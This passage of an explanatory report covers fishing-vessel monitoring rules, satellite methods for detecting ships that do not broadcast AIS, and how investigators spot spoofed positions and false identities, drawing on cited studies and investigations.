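| What starts the procedure | The crew notices a failure, or officials report one | The crew notices a failure, or the authority reports one after 12 hours without data | Two missed reports and unsuccessful attempts to restore contact |
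| Manual position reports | As officials instruct | Every 4 hours | Every 6 hours |
| Deadline | Repair within 30 days, or before leaving port if that is sooner | Return to port if manual reports stop; no new trip until the device works, unless authorities allow it | After 30 days, stop fishing and return to port; the flag State may allow 15 more days |
| Lawful switch-off | During long stays in port or long periods outside the fishery, after notice | In port or at a landing site, after notice | In port, if the flag State informs the commission |

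Manual reports are weak evidence because they come from the people whose conduct is in doubt. The EU and the Pacific commission both label them so that analysts can distinguish them from automatic reports, but the label does not verify the position. In the Pacific, a vessel can fish for a month with its own crew reporting its positions, and it may also be able to transfer its catch at sea. The International Seafood Sustainability Foundation (ISSF), which works on tuna fisheries, has criticised the commission for not banning transshipment during VMS failures. The commission has deferred reform of its transshipment rules for six years in a row, according to World Fishing's *Delivering on science while delaying monitoring for Pacific tuna fisheries*.

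The EU procedure is slow to start if the captain is dishonest. A captain who has cut the power will probably wait for a call before sending manual reports, whereas an honest one begins as soon as the fault appears. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025) requires the authority to make that call only after 12 hours without data, or about six missed reports at the current two-hour interval. The flag State must check the device and investigate possible tampering only if such silences occur more than three times in a calendar year, though a suspicious authority can start an inquiry earlier.

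US officials have more discretion. A captain whose unit fails on the high seas must contact the enforcement office as soon as possible during business hours and follow its instructions. Officials may order the vessel to stop fishing, stow its gear, return to port or report its position at set intervals. This lets them treat a vessel with a history of violations more strictly than one with a broken antenna, but makes the outcome less predictable than under the Pacific timetable.

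Under the US rule for the Northeast, crews cannot save fishing days by stopping their vessel's tracking signal. Several fisheries there limit the number of days each vessel may spend at sea. If a vessel's monitoring unit stops sending its hourly signal, officials deduct the silent time from the vessel's allowance. To avoid the deduction, the owner must show that an unavoidable malfunction or disruption was the more likely cause, and that the vessel was in port at the time or had properly declared itself out of the fishery.

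The same rule defines tampering as any activity that "may affect the unit's ability to operate or signal properly", or to compute and report its position accurately. Because this includes acts that only might affect the unit, officials do not have to show that a false position resulted. A separate US rule for vessels that catch Atlantic tuna, swordfish and similar species, reproduced by FindLaw, also prohibits attempts to tamper.

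### Small boats in the EU

More than three-quarters of the active vessels in the European fleet belong to small-scale fisheries, and many have never carried a tracking device. Regulation 2023/2842 extends the tracking requirement to vessels of every length, and the detailed rules have applied since 10 January 2026. Boats under 12 metres may use a portable device, which stores positions while out of network range and must send them before the boat enters port.

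Member States may exempt some boats under 9 metres until 31 December 2029. To qualify, a boat must never spend more than 24 hours at sea and must not be subject to restrictions in any protected fishing area where it works. It must also either stay on the landward side of the coastal baselines or fish within six nautical miles of them using only passive gear, such as pots and set nets.

Portable devices make tracking affordable for small boats, but they are easier to separate from the boat than fixed devices. A skipper may take the device ashore after each trip, which would count as interference on a larger vessel. A stored track shows where the device went, so an inspector may still need other evidence that the boat was with it.

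From 10 July 2027, larger vessels must report at least every 30 minutes instead of every two hours, although flag States may allow hourly reports from vessels that fish beyond the territorial sea and away from restricted areas. At 10 knots, a vessel reporting every two hours could travel ten nautical miles into a closed area and leave again between reports. With reports every 30 minutes, that distance falls to two and a half nautical miles.

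### How common is tampering?

No one appears to have measured the rate of VMS tampering in any of the three regimes. Authorities can count units that stop reporting, but that count includes ordinary breakdowns and misses units that keep reporting false positions. The AIS disabling rates of Welch and colleagues are no substitute, because crews can usually switch off AIS with much less risk.

Under the Pacific commission's standards, member governments are to audit a representative sample of installed units every year. Auditors measure each unit's accuracy and delay, inspect its power supply and connections, and note any evidence of tampering. If governments chose the samples at random and published the results, anyone could estimate the share of installed units that show signs of tampering.

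WCPFC's *Annual Report on the Commission Vessel Monitoring System (VMS)* (2026) counts 1,503 vessels that fished beyond their national waters in 2025. For 392 of them, or about 26%, the commission has not received an audit report since 2011. The annual report also says that most VMS cases that flag States investigate concern reporting problems, and that they often end with no infraction found. Most reporting gaps may be innocent, but governments investigating their own vessels may also rarely find proof, especially when nobody has examined the unit.

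Even the number of vessels that should have appeared in the system is uncertain. Provisional figures for 2025 show 355 Japanese vessels fishing beyond Japan's waters, but the commission tracked only 313. According to the annual report, such differences may indicate gaps in reporting or may arise because the system covers only some EEZs.

Enforcement cases are hard to interpret for similar reasons. During a three-week operation in May 2026, Pacific island authorities verified more than 200 boats, carried out 61 inspections at sea and in port, and apprehended two vessels. Atuna's *WCPO ‘Operation Tui Moana’ Identifies Two IUU Boats* (2026) lists VMS non-reporting among the suspected offences, along with unauthorised refuelling, unauthorised transshipment and faulty catch records. These were not court findings, and "non-reporting" can describe a broken unit as well as a disabled one. The other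 alleged offences make an innocent failure less likely, but they do not prove tampering.

The legal text reproduced in The Outlaw Ocean Project's *Control Regulation* treats failure to record, store and report VMS data accurately as a breach in itself, so an EU prosecutor may not need to prove more than that failure. If authorities class a breach as serious, both the licence holder and the captain who was in command receive penalty points. Enough points lead to the suspension or permanent loss of the fishing licence.

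### Who may see the data

VMS is harder to falsify than AIS, but far fewer people can check its data. EU flag States must restrict the data to official purposes, which can include science, and prevent unauthorised access. They automatically forward a vessel's positions to another member State when the vessel enters that State's waters. US type-approval rules treat protected fisheries information as confidential, and NMFS or the person who supplied it must approve in writing any release beyond authorised bodies.

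The Pacific commission shares more data among governments. A flag State can see its own vessels. A coastal State can see vessels in its EEZ if it has requested that coverage, as well as vessels on the high seas within 100 nautical miles of its EEZ. The public still has no access, and the commission relies on flag States to explain why some vessels are not reporting their positions. If a flag State says such a vessel is in port or outside the commission's area, the system records that status on the State's word.

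Fishers want their VMS tracks kept secret because a detailed track shows competitors where the fish are, which is also why some of them switch off AIS. If the VMS tracks of the trawlers off Alaska had been public, their crews would have had more reason to interfere with the VMS units too. Governments also need the industry's cooperation to install and maintain the equipment, and confidentiality makes it easier to get.

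Some governments publish their VMS data. Indonesia began putting its vessel tracks on a public online map in 2017, and Peru followed in 2018. Global Fishing Watch, which runs the map, argues that open data lets governments, journalists, researchers and the public monitor activity at sea and hold operators to account. ISSF's *RFMO Vessel Monitoring Systems* (2022), which compares the rules of regional fisheries bodies, notes that some non-governmental organisations promote AIS as a tool for transparency and public accountability.

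Taiwan said that the *Hung Yu 212*'s VMS kept reporting during the vessel's AIS gaps. That may well be true, but nobody outside the government could compare the two tracks. A defendant in a US court is better placed, because the rules allow the defendant to challenge the reliability of VMS technology, though they also require the manufacturer to provide expert support for the government's case.

Publishing tracks after a delay would meet part of the fishers' objection. Last season's positions would be little help in finding tuna, which move, but outsiders could still check the tracks for unexplained gaps and visits to closed areas. The delay would protect trawlers less, because their best grounds may stay productive for years.

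## Finding ships that broadcast nothing

A fishing vessel that carries no AIS unit leaves no gap in AIS records for analysts to study, and its VMS reports, if it sends any, go only to governments, so outsiders have to find the ship itself. Satellites can detect it by radar, by daylight photography, by its lamps at night, or by its radio emissions. Analysts then compare the detections with AIS records and call a ship that matches no public AIS broadcast a dark vessel.

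### What each sensor can detect

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends radio pulses down to the sea and records the echoes. Smooth water reflects most of a pulse away from the satellite, while a steel hull returns much of it, so a ship appears as a bright spot on a dark background. SAR works at night and through cloud. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) used images from Sentinel-1, a European radar mission with a resolution of about 20 metres. The study missed most vessels shorter than 15 metres, although a small metal boat sometimes reflects strongly enough to appear. Rough seas return a brighter echo and can hide a small boat. Sentinel-1 also takes few images of the open ocean.

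Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight. They give the clearest evidence of what kind of ship is present, because the sharpest commercial images have a resolution below one metre. They don't work in cloud, haze or darkness.

Night-light sensors detect a ship's lamps. The main one, VIIRS, flies on US weather satellites and covers the globe every day. Its resolution is 375 to 750 metres, according to *Vessel detection and classification from spaceborne optical images*, so it cannot show a hull. A small wooden boat with a few bulbs may appear in its images while a large unlit ship does not.

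RF geolocation finds a ship by the radio signals it emits, such as those of its navigation radar, so it cannot detect a ship that emits none. *Pairing AIS with RF* (Grimm, Jongman and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial satellites that cover up to 300,000 square kilometres in one pass and locate a ship to within about a kilometre in good conditions. The signals do not identify the ship, and one ship with several transmitters can produce several detections.

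| Sensor | Smallest ship | Time between passes | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR (Sentinel-1) | About 15 m, with many misses below 25 m | About 6 days with two satellites, 12 with one | Rough seas, sea ice, wooden or fibreglass hulls, ships close together |
| Optical imagery | Small boats at the finest resolution | 5 days for Europe's Sentinel-2; commercial satellites on request | Cloud, haze, darkness |
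| Night-light imagery | Boats of 10 to 20 m, if lit | 1 day | Cloud, ships without bright lights |
| RF geolocation | No fixed length, but the ship must transmit | About 3 hours | Radio silence; crowded waters make matching harder |

### From a radar image to a list of dark vessels

To find ships in a Sentinel-1 image, Paolo and colleagues compared each pixel with a ring of sea around it. Their program flagged a pixel as a possible ship if

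brightness > μ + nσ

where μ is the average brightness of the ring, σ is its standard deviation and n is a threshold. If the surrounding sea had an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a threshold of 20 would flag anything brighter than 50. The team set n between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the period, so that the program always found about 60% of vessels between 15 and 20 metres long. Comparing each pixel with its own surroundings lets the same rule work on calm and rough seas. It works less well when ships are within a kilometre of each other, because a bright neighbour raises the background.

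Many bright objects are not ships. To remove oil platforms and wind turbines, the team took the median brightness of each pixel over six months of images. A turbine appears in almost every image, so it stays bright in the median, while a passing ship disappears. The team then deleted the stationary objects, which also removed ships anchored for a long time.

Large reflectors also produce "ghosts", faint copies of themselves a few kilometres away along the satellite's direction of travel. The distance is predictable, so the team searched for pairs with that spacing and discarded the dimmer object. This removed about 120,000 of 23.1 million detections. The team also excluded sea ice and waters within a kilometre of shore.

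A neural network then estimated, from a small image of each remaining object, whether the object was real and how long it was. It was right about whether an object was present in 97.5% of test cases. Its typical error in length was 21.9 metres, small enough to tell a trawler from a supertanker but not one trawler from another. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) extends this approach to estimating a ship's tonnage, which an analyst could compare with the ship's AIS record. It reports that there is no large public collection of radar images labelled with tonnage for training such models.

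The next task is to work out where each broadcasting ship was when the satellite took the image. The nearest AIS message may be minutes or hours old, and a ship can turn or slow down in that time. In *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (2022), Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues estimated these positions from how ships had moved in the past. For example, they found tugs travelling at 10 knots in a year of AIS data, about 10 billion positions, and recorded where each tug was ten minutes later. This gave them a map of probabilities centred about three kilometres ahead of the starting point. They made 1,296 of these maps, one for each combination of six ship types, six speeds and 36 time intervals.

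Most ships had one AIS position before the image and another after it, so the team combined two maps, one for each position. When the nearest position was within ten minutes of the image, they took a weighted average. For longer intervals they multiplied the maps, which favours places the ship could have reached from the first position and from which it could still have reached the second.

Kroodsma and colleagues then derived a rule for deciding whether a radar detection is a particular broadcasting ship:

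p × d > D × d + f

Here p is the probability, per square kilometre, that the broadcasting ship was at the place of the detection, and d is the chance that radar detects a ship like it. D and f are the numbers of non-broadcasting ships and false detections per square kilometre. The rule accepts a match when the broadcasting ship is a more likely explanation than a non-broadcasting ship or a false detection.

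Suppose a region has one dark vessel per 10,000 square kilometres and negligible false detections. If a broadcasting ship must have been within an area of 10 square kilometres, p is about 0.1 per square kilometre there, a thousand times the density of dark vessels, and a detection in that area is almost certainly that ship. After a long AIS gap, the ship might be anywhere in 20,000 square kilometres. Then p is only 0.00005 per square kilometre, half the density of dark vessels, and the rule rejects the match. Analysts are therefore more likely to count a ship as dark where AIS reception is poor, even if it is broadcasting.

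Paolo and colleagues adjusted these scores for how well the ship's length in AIS agreed with its length on radar. They estimated that 17 million broadcasting ships should have appeared in their images, and chose the score threshold that produced that many matches. The share of ships they found to be untracked depends on that estimate. If the estimate was too high, the threshold let through false matches, which counted some untracked ships as tracked.

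### Why a moving ship appears in the wrong place

A SAR satellite uses the changing frequency of the echoes to work out where an object lies along its flight path. A ship moving towards or away from the satellite changes the frequency too, so the image shows it displaced along that path. The displacement is

slant range × radial speed ÷ satellite speed

where slant range is the straight-line distance from satellite to ship, and radial speed is the part of the ship's speed directed towards or away from the satellite. At a range of 850 kilometres, with a radial speed of 5 metres per second and a satellite speed of 7.5 kilometres per second, the ship appears about 570 metres from its true position. Because the satellite looks down at an angle, a ship would have to sail straight across its path at roughly 16 knots to have that radial speed. A ship sailing parallel to the path is hardly displaced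 at all.

Two such ships travelling in opposite directions are displaced in opposite directions, so the distance between them in the image can be wrong by more than a kilometre. In a busy shipping lane, an analyst who ignored this could match each AIS track to the wrong ship. The analyst might also fail to match a ship that was broadcasting correctly, and so record a dark vessel in one place and a broadcast with no ship in another.

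AIS gives a ship's speed and course, so matching software can calculate how far the ship will be displaced in the radar image and look for it there. The software cannot do this for a dark vessel, because its speed and course are unknown. A position error of half a kilometre rarely matters when researchers count a fleet, but it could matter a great deal to a prosecutor trying to show that a vessel was just inside a closed area.

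Faster objects appear further from their true positions. Cars on coastal highways can appear more than a kilometre from the road, sometimes in the sea. Paolo and colleagues calculated where this traffic would appear and removed the detections there, about 1% of the total.

### How much fishing AIS misses

Paolo and colleagues applied this method to 753,030 Sentinel-1 images taken between October 2016 and February 2022, and compared the ships they detected with 53 billion AIS messages. The images covered just over 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts, but that area contains more than three-quarters of industrial activity at sea. On average, it held about 63,300 ships at any moment, a little under half of them fishing vessels.

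The team found that 72 to 76% of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21 to 30% of other ships, such as tankers, cargo ships and ferries.

| Ship length | Share that the radar method detected |
|---|---|
| 15 to 20 m | About 60% |
| 25 m | More than 70% |
| 25 to 50 m | About 80% |
| Over 50 m | More than 95% |

The team measured these rates on ships that had sent an AIS position within two minutes of the image and so should have appeared in it. Many industrial fishing vessels are only 10 to 20 metres long. Small vessels are also less likely to carry AIS, so the true untracked share is probably higher than 72 to 76%.

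False detections are harder to measure, because nobody has a record of where ships were absent. The team examined waters with very little AIS traffic, in countries where most ships broadcast and reception is good, and found 5.4 unmatched detections per 10,000 square kilometres. The team calculated that even if all of these were errors, only about 2% of its detections would be false.

A bigger uncertainty is which ships were fishing. At this resolution a trawler and a small cargo ship can look alike, so the team trained another model to identify fishing vessels from their estimated length and surroundings, including depth, distance from port, water temperature and the usual traffic. It classified 90.5% of test cases correctly. The range of 72 to 76% comes from changing the assumed mix of fishing and other vessels, and does not include errors in detecting ships or matching them to AIS. Because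 the model was trained on vessels that broadcast AIS, it is less reliable where the untracked share is highest, such as in parts of Southeast Asia.

Even so, these errors are too small to explain how much radar and AIS differ on where fishing happens. AIS data alone suggest that Europe and Asia have similar amounts of industrial fishing, but Asia has 70% of the fishing vessels detected by radar. AIS data also suggest that European countries do more than ten times as much fishing in their Mediterranean waters as African countries do in theirs, but radar found similar numbers of vessels on both sides.

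### What "not publicly tracked" means

An untracked vessel may be operating legally. Many fishing vessels are not required to carry AIS, and some of those without it report by VMS. Other untracked vessels do broadcast, but no receiver picks up their messages. Paolo and colleagues found that most of the untracked cargo ships and tankers in Asia were in areas where satellites receive AIS poorly. Some governments also restrict access to the messages that shore stations receive.

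The 72 to 76% figure includes vessels that never broadcast, so it is not comparable with the 3.2 to 6.0% of vessel time that Welch and colleagues attributed to suspected disabling.

Kroodsma and colleagues tried to identify the untracked vessels in two tuna fishing grounds, one north of Madagascar and one between French Polynesia and Kiribati. They ordered 24 images taken between August 2019 and January 2020 by RADARSAT-2, a Canadian radar satellite. The images showed 493 vessels, 102 of which matched no AIS track.

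These images had larger pixels than those of Sentinel-1 and missed more small vessels. They showed over 90% of 60-metre vessels but only about 20% of 20-metre ones, so for every 20-metre vessel detected, about five were present. After correcting for this, the team estimated that the images of the Indian Ocean area covered 172 non-broadcasting vessels, give or take 30, of which the radar had detected 88. Between 32 and 40% of the fishing vessels there were not broadcasting, compared with 10 to 12% in the Pacific area.

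The team then checked the official list of vessels authorised to fish for tuna in the Indian Ocean. About 38% of Taiwan's listed vessels and 39% of the Seychelles' did not appear in AIS data, enough to account for all the dark vessels in the images. The team knew of no AIS requirement for the Seychelles' vessels, and Taiwan did not introduce one until January 2022. Many of the dark vessels may therefore have been authorised vessels that were not required to broadcast.

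Vessels that don't broadcast are still worth checking. Kroodsma and colleagues report that only a handful of the few hundred vessels on the international list of those caught in IUU fishing broadcast AIS in 2020 and 2021. But many lawful vessels also lack AIS, so a radar detection needs supporting evidence, such as a fishing ban that covers every vessel in the area.

### The fleets in North Korean waters

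In 2017 the UN Security Council prohibited other countries from buying fishing rights in North Korea's waters. South Korea's coast guard still saw hundreds of vessels crossing into the area, few of which broadcast AIS. In *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2020) combined radar, optical images, night lights and AIS to count them. It was the first time researchers had publicly used all four on entire fleets at this scale.

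Most of the foreign vessels were pair trawlers, which work two at a time with a net between them. The team trained a neural network to recognise the pairs in 22 days of optical images with a resolution of three metres. They then ordered sharper images, at 0.72 metres, to confirm its detections, and checked the fleet's size and position with three radar satellites. They counted at least 796 pair trawlers in 2017 and 588 in 2018.

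Another group of vessels attracts squid with powerful lamps, with up to 700 bulbs on a ship 55 to 60 metres long. Chinese vessels are much brighter than the others in the region, so the team could identify them in night-light images, finding at least 108 in 2017 and 130 in 2018.

On 24 October 2017, a radar satellite and a night-light sensor passed over the area two hours apart. The radar detected the unlit pair trawlers, which the night-light sensor missed. The radar missed the North Korean squid boats, which are wooden, 10 to 20 metres long and carry only 5 to 20 bulbs, but the night-light sensor detected them.

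The team matched 140 of the trawlers to AIS signals, which led back to Chinese ports and fishing grounds. The other trawlers were not broadcasting, so their Chinese origin is inferred from those 140 matches, the vessels' similar appearance and South Korean inspections.

Any vessel without permission from China or North Korea was fishing illegally, and either government would have violated UN sanctions by approving the fishing. Park and colleagues could therefore count vessels as illegal without knowing who had authorised each one. They counted more than 900 in 2017 and more than 700 in 2018. They assumed that these vessels caught squid at about the same rate as smaller ones nearby, and so estimated the catch over the two years at more than 164,000 tonnes, worth over $440 million.

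South Korea's coast guard had also counted vessels entering and leaving the area, which gave the team an independent check. In 2017 the satellite estimate of fishing days was 70% of the number implied by the coast guard's counts, and in 2018 it was 91%. This is good agreement, since cloud and incomplete coverage make an undercount likely.

The team also estimated that about 3,000 North Korean boats fished in Russian waters in 2018, although Russia had authorised fewer than 100 since 2014. The larger foreign trawlers had probably displaced them. The boats were poorly equipped for such a long trip, and 505 North Korean boats washed ashore in Japan between 2014 and 2018, often with dead crew on board.

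Park reported in *No longer a secret* that dark vessels were about as active in 2019 as before but much less active in 2020, perhaps because of the pandemic and closer satellite monitoring. The later global study found an even denser fleet on the other side of the Korean peninsula. That fleet peaked every May, when China closes its waters to fishing, and shrank by 85% when North Korea shut its borders during the pandemic.

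### Fishing in protected areas

Two studies in the same issue of *Science* in July 2025 used the radar data to look for fishing vessels in marine protected areas, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach et al., 2025) found industrial fishing vessels in 47% of the world's coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor, Orofino et al., 2025) found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres, a ninth of the density in unprotected coastal waters.

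The difference comes mostly from which areas they studied. Raynor and colleagues included only areas that ban industrial fishing, and based their main estimate on 455 of them. Beckwith's *Two studies reveal global patterns of industrial fishing across marine protected areas* reports that Seguin and colleagues analysed 6,021 areas with all levels of protection. Many of these allow industrial fishing, so a trawler inside one may be there lawfully.

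Neither result shows that bans keep fishing vessels out. Seguin and colleagues found that a protected area's size and remoteness predicted fishing better than its official category did. Governments may have placed the strictest reserves where few vessels wanted to fish anyway. Orofino, who worked on the other study, makes the same point in UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing*.

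Both studies found that AIS missed most of the vessels detected in these areas. Seguin and colleagues could not match 67% of their detections to AIS, rising to 80% in areas in the strictest official category. Including the untracked vessels raised their estimate of fishing effort by 28%. In areas that ban industrial fishing, AIS missed almost 90% of the fishing vessels detected by radar, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing*. Radar found vessels in 163 areas where AIS showed none.

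These high percentages need some caution, because a false detection never matches an AIS track and so always counts as an untracked vessel. A few such errors hardly change the result in busy waters, but they could make up much of the total in an almost empty reserve. Raynor and colleagues found only 0.5 fishing vessels per 10,000 square kilometres, about a tenth of the upper limit on false detections that Paolo and colleagues had calculated. The actual error rate must be well below that limit, since errors cannot outnumber detections, but the limit is too loose to show how many of the few detections in these reserves were real vessels. Any false detections would only strengthen the main finding that the reserves contain little industrial fishing by vessels large enough for radar to detect.

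A vessel in a satellite image may be passing through a protected area rather than fishing there. Seguin and Mouillot report in *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* that the number of radar detections in each protected area was highly correlated with the hours of fishing estimated from AIS. Detections are therefore a reasonable guide to fishing across many areas, but they do not show what any one vessel was doing. The method also misses vessels under 15 metres and a significant share of those between 15 and 30 metres.

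### Tankers and transfers at sea

Radar can also reveal merchant shipping that has disappeared from AIS. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) found that a radar measure of activity at Russian ports rose by 0.727 log points, or roughly a factor of two, relative to the number of port calls in AIS. The gap was largest after the December 2022 embargo on Russian oil. The study concludes that radar still captured activity that was missing from AIS, but it does not estimate how much oil was involved.

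Finding a secret transfer of cargo between two ships is harder. A program can search for two large ships side by side away from port and check whether AIS shows both there. Park and colleagues used a similar idea to find pair trawlers on radar, by counting vessels within 535 metres of one another. But two tankers tied together may look like a single object at Sentinel-1's resolution, and that object may match one tanker's AIS track, so the other goes unnoticed. Sharper optical images can separate the hulls if the sky is clear. Even then, an image of two ships side by side does not show whether oil moved between them, or in which direction.

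### Matching radio detections to AIS

Radio detections are more frequent than radar images but harder to match, because they don't give a ship's length. Grimm and colleagues tested how well software could match them. Companies do not publish their radio data, so the team made artificial detections from real AIS tracks of cargo ships off the United States. They took a ship's position every three to four hours and added a random error averaging one kilometre.

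The team had designed a statistical model that compares a detection with a ship's whole track. A much simpler method beat it. For each nearby track, the simpler method calculates

distance ÷ 6 km + time difference ÷ 3 hours

and chooses the track with the lowest score. If one ship passed 1.5 kilometres from the detection six minutes before it, the score is 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.28. If another passed only 0.6 kilometres away but an hour and a half earlier, the score is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so the method chooses the first ship.

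In about 64% of cases, only one track was close enough to consider. When there were several, the simple method chose correctly 90.1% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the best version of the statistical model and an expected 41.4% for random choice.

To imitate dark vessels, the team removed the AIS tracks of a fifth of the ships. For 70% of the detections from these ships, no other ship was near enough to match, so the software would correctly report a dark vessel. The remaining 984 detections had a broadcasting ship nearby, so the software could mistake the dark vessel for its neighbour. When the simple method scored one of these detections and one from a ship that was broadcasting, it gave the broadcasting ship the better score about 90% of the time.

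Performance would probably be worse in practice, because the artificial data contained no missed signals or false alarms and the team used only cargo ships with nearly continuous AIS tracks. Fishing vessels, most of which use Class B units, leave sparser tracks.

### Processing images in orbit

Satellites normally send whole images to the ground for analysis, which can take hours or days, so a patrol boat may arrive long after the ship has left. Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues (2026), in *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain*, moved part of the analysis onto CogniSAT-6, a small optical satellite. Its computer finds ships in an image and stores their positions and sizes. When the satellite photographs the same place again, usually two or three days later, the computer pairs ships of similar size that have stayed within a kilometre. It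 then transmits only the ships it cannot pair, which are likely to have arrived since the first image. Sending coordinates instead of images can cut the delay from hours to minutes.

The team tested the method on seven pairs of images on the ground and three in orbit, and counted only ships at least 60 metres long, which excludes most fishing vessels. They called a pairing plausible if the two ships had similar sizes and positions, even if they were different ships. In all but one test, over 80% of the pairings were plausible, and the method found over 80% of the plausible pairings available. When the team used AIS to check whether the paired ships were the same ship, the share of correct pairings ranged from 33% to 100%. The low results came partly from crowded anchorages, where one tanker can leave and a similar one take its place, and partly from ships without AIS, whose identity nobody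 could check.

Off Dakar, the method found the same dark vessel in two images taken eight days apart. Off Port Said, cloud hid most of the ships. An error in locating the images also made the software compare the wrong areas, so it found no correct pairs. The team obtained the published Port Said result only after switching off the part of the software that had failed.

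## How false positions and false identities enter the data

Radar can reveal a ship that broadcasts nothing, but a ship that broadcasts false information leaves a track that looks like any other, so an analyst may see no reason to check it. In *How Illegal Fishing Ships Hide* (Nautilus, 2024), economist Jennifer Raynor, who led one of the radar studies of protected areas, suggests that bad data may sometimes be harder to deal with than no data.

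A false position or identity can enter AIS data through the satellite navigation signals a ship receives, its transponder, the identity numbers stored in that transponder, or the networks ashore that collect the messages. Counterfeit satellite signals mislead the ship's crew, while false data added ashore misleads only people who track the ship on a map.

### Counterfeit satellite signals

In GNSS spoofing, a transmitter outside the ship causes the ship's receiver to calculate a false position. The crew sees that position on its own charts, nearby ships receive it by AIS, and governments may receive it through VMS or LRIT.

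Because the transmitter covers an area, it falsifies the reported positions of many ships at once, whatever their flag or owner. Raymaker and colleagues searched for this pattern in worldwide AIS data from late November 2024 to early February 2025 and found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of spoofing.

In December 2019 SkyTruth, an environmental nonprofit that works with satellite data, reported that ships' AIS positions were scattering into rings at several places on the Chinese coast, mostly oil terminals. This happened as soon as the ships came within a few miles of a point on shore. In *AIS ship tracking data shows false vessel tracks circling above Point Reyes*, the data analyst Bjorn Bergman explains how SkyTruth ruled out a fault in the ships' equipment. A public map of data from fitness trackers, which use GPS but not AIS, had the same rings, so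 the interference was in the satellite positioning itself. SkyTruth could not establish whether someone meant to hide the tankers or had another reason to disrupt GPS there.

### False positions from the ship's own transponder

In self-spoofing, the ship's GPS works and the crew knows the ship's true position, but its transponder broadcasts a false one. Anyone who controls the ship's AIS equipment, usually the crew or the operator, can do this. Authorities and map users see the ship at the false position. Nearby ships lose the AIS symbol that should warn them of the vessel, though they can still detect its hull by radar.

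A ship that broadcasts a false position still transmits from its true one, so antennas out of range of the false position can receive the signal. Global Fishing Watch (2023) describes the *Loura B*, a 183-metre tanker that entered the Black Sea on 25 April 2023. Its AIS messages soon placed it at anchor 40 miles off Romania, but an antenna in the Russian port of Novorossiysk, 400 miles to the east and far out of normal range, was receiving them.

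A ship at anchor drifts with wind and current, so its positions vary naturally. The *Loura B*'s reported positions at the false anchorage instead all fell inside a small rectangle, where satellite images showed no ship. In 2026, Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London found at least 12 sanctioned tankers in the Black Sea broadcasting positions with no drift, according to h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026).

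False tracks of moving ships often repeat the same segment exactly or jump a long way in an instant. On 25 March 2023 the reported position of another tanker, the *Tivy Gold*, jumped 400 miles from a line of positions near Bulgaria to the Russian port of Taman, where the ship docked. When it left two days later, its track jumped back to the same line. Eleven radar images taken before and after the visit showed no ship at its reported positions.

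These traces are good evidence that the position was false, but they do not show why. The *Tivy Gold* used a berth that a shipping agency listed as reserved for sunflower oil. The *Katsuyama*, which broadcast false positions for more than a month, later loaded at the same berth and delivered 34,500 tonnes of sunflower oil to India. Bergman, who also wrote this analysis, says the operators' motives are uncertain.

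Fishing vessels have come under suspicion less often. In early 2024 Bergman noticed a trawler off Mauritania whose AIS track jumped impossible distances instead of showing the steady movement of a vessel towing a net. Nautilus reports that his system for comparing AIS with radar images had flagged the trawler, and that he thought it was mixing real and false positions. He suspected this might be the first hard evidence of fishing vessels using false tracks as alibis. Such a track could place a trawler hundreds of miles from where it was fishing illegally.

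Bergman was still investigating, however, and the jumps alone do not rule out a faulty unit. He also had no evidence of what the trawler caught or where. The problem may have reached fisheries, but this case cannot be used to estimate how many fishing vessels do this. Bergman thinks the practice is spreading among tankers, possibly because some AIS transmitters now come with built-in spoofing modes.

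Some wrong positions follow a simple rule, such as a constant offset or a coordinate with its sign reversed. If a tracking unit reported west longitudes as east, a trawler at 20° north, 17° west, just off Mauritania, would appear in the desert of northern Chad. As it sailed west, its reported track would move east. An analyst who recognises the rule can recover the real track, so this is a poor way to conceal a vessel's position.

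### False and shared identities

A ship can also report its true position under a false identity. Nearby ships can still steer clear of it but may be unable to call it. *Maritime Communications* (2022) explains that marine radios use the MMSI to address a call to a particular vessel, so a call to a false number may reach a different ship or none. The false identity mainly affects authorities and map users, who attribute the voyage to the wrong vessel.

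The crudest method is to invent an MMSI. Oceana lists common signs: a nonsensical number such as 123456789, first three digits that match none of the roughly 290 country codes, or a valid country code followed only by zeros. Several ships may broadcast the same invented number at once.

When two ships transmit the same MMSI, software that treats each MMSI as one vessel joins their positions into a single track. If one ship is off Spain and the other off Peru, the track jumps between them every few minutes. This can look like a falsified position even though both ships are reporting their positions correctly. Analysts can separate the two tracks because each is continuous, then compare the names and other details sent with the MMSI. Conflicting names during the same period support a finding of identity spoofing, but an innocently reassigned MMSI may also explain them.

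Taking the identity of a scrapped ship avoids this clash, because the original will never broadcast again. A tanker that transmits the scrapped ship's name and IMO number also appears in ship databases as a real vessel with a plausible history. However, it can be detected because it is moving while the registers list the ship as broken up, and its dimensions may not match the ship's. A change of IMO number is also suspicious in itself. The encyclopedia article *Russian shadow fleet* mentions that the tanker *Arcusat*, formerly the *Tia*, changed its number.

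US Coast Guard specialists examined seized tankers and found that some carried several AIS devices and one had equipment that could switch between several ship names. These findings are from The Insider's *“Shadow fleet” vessels found to have remote control and data deletion software*, which cites a Wall Street Journal article.

In September 2026 The i Paper described a more elaborate method, the "handshake", in a story reproduced in FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Water* (2026). A tanker carrying sanctioned Russian oil meets a fishing vessel at sea, and the two swap identification numbers, flags and details of their departure and arrival ports. Each then continues under the other's identity. They may meet again later to switch back.

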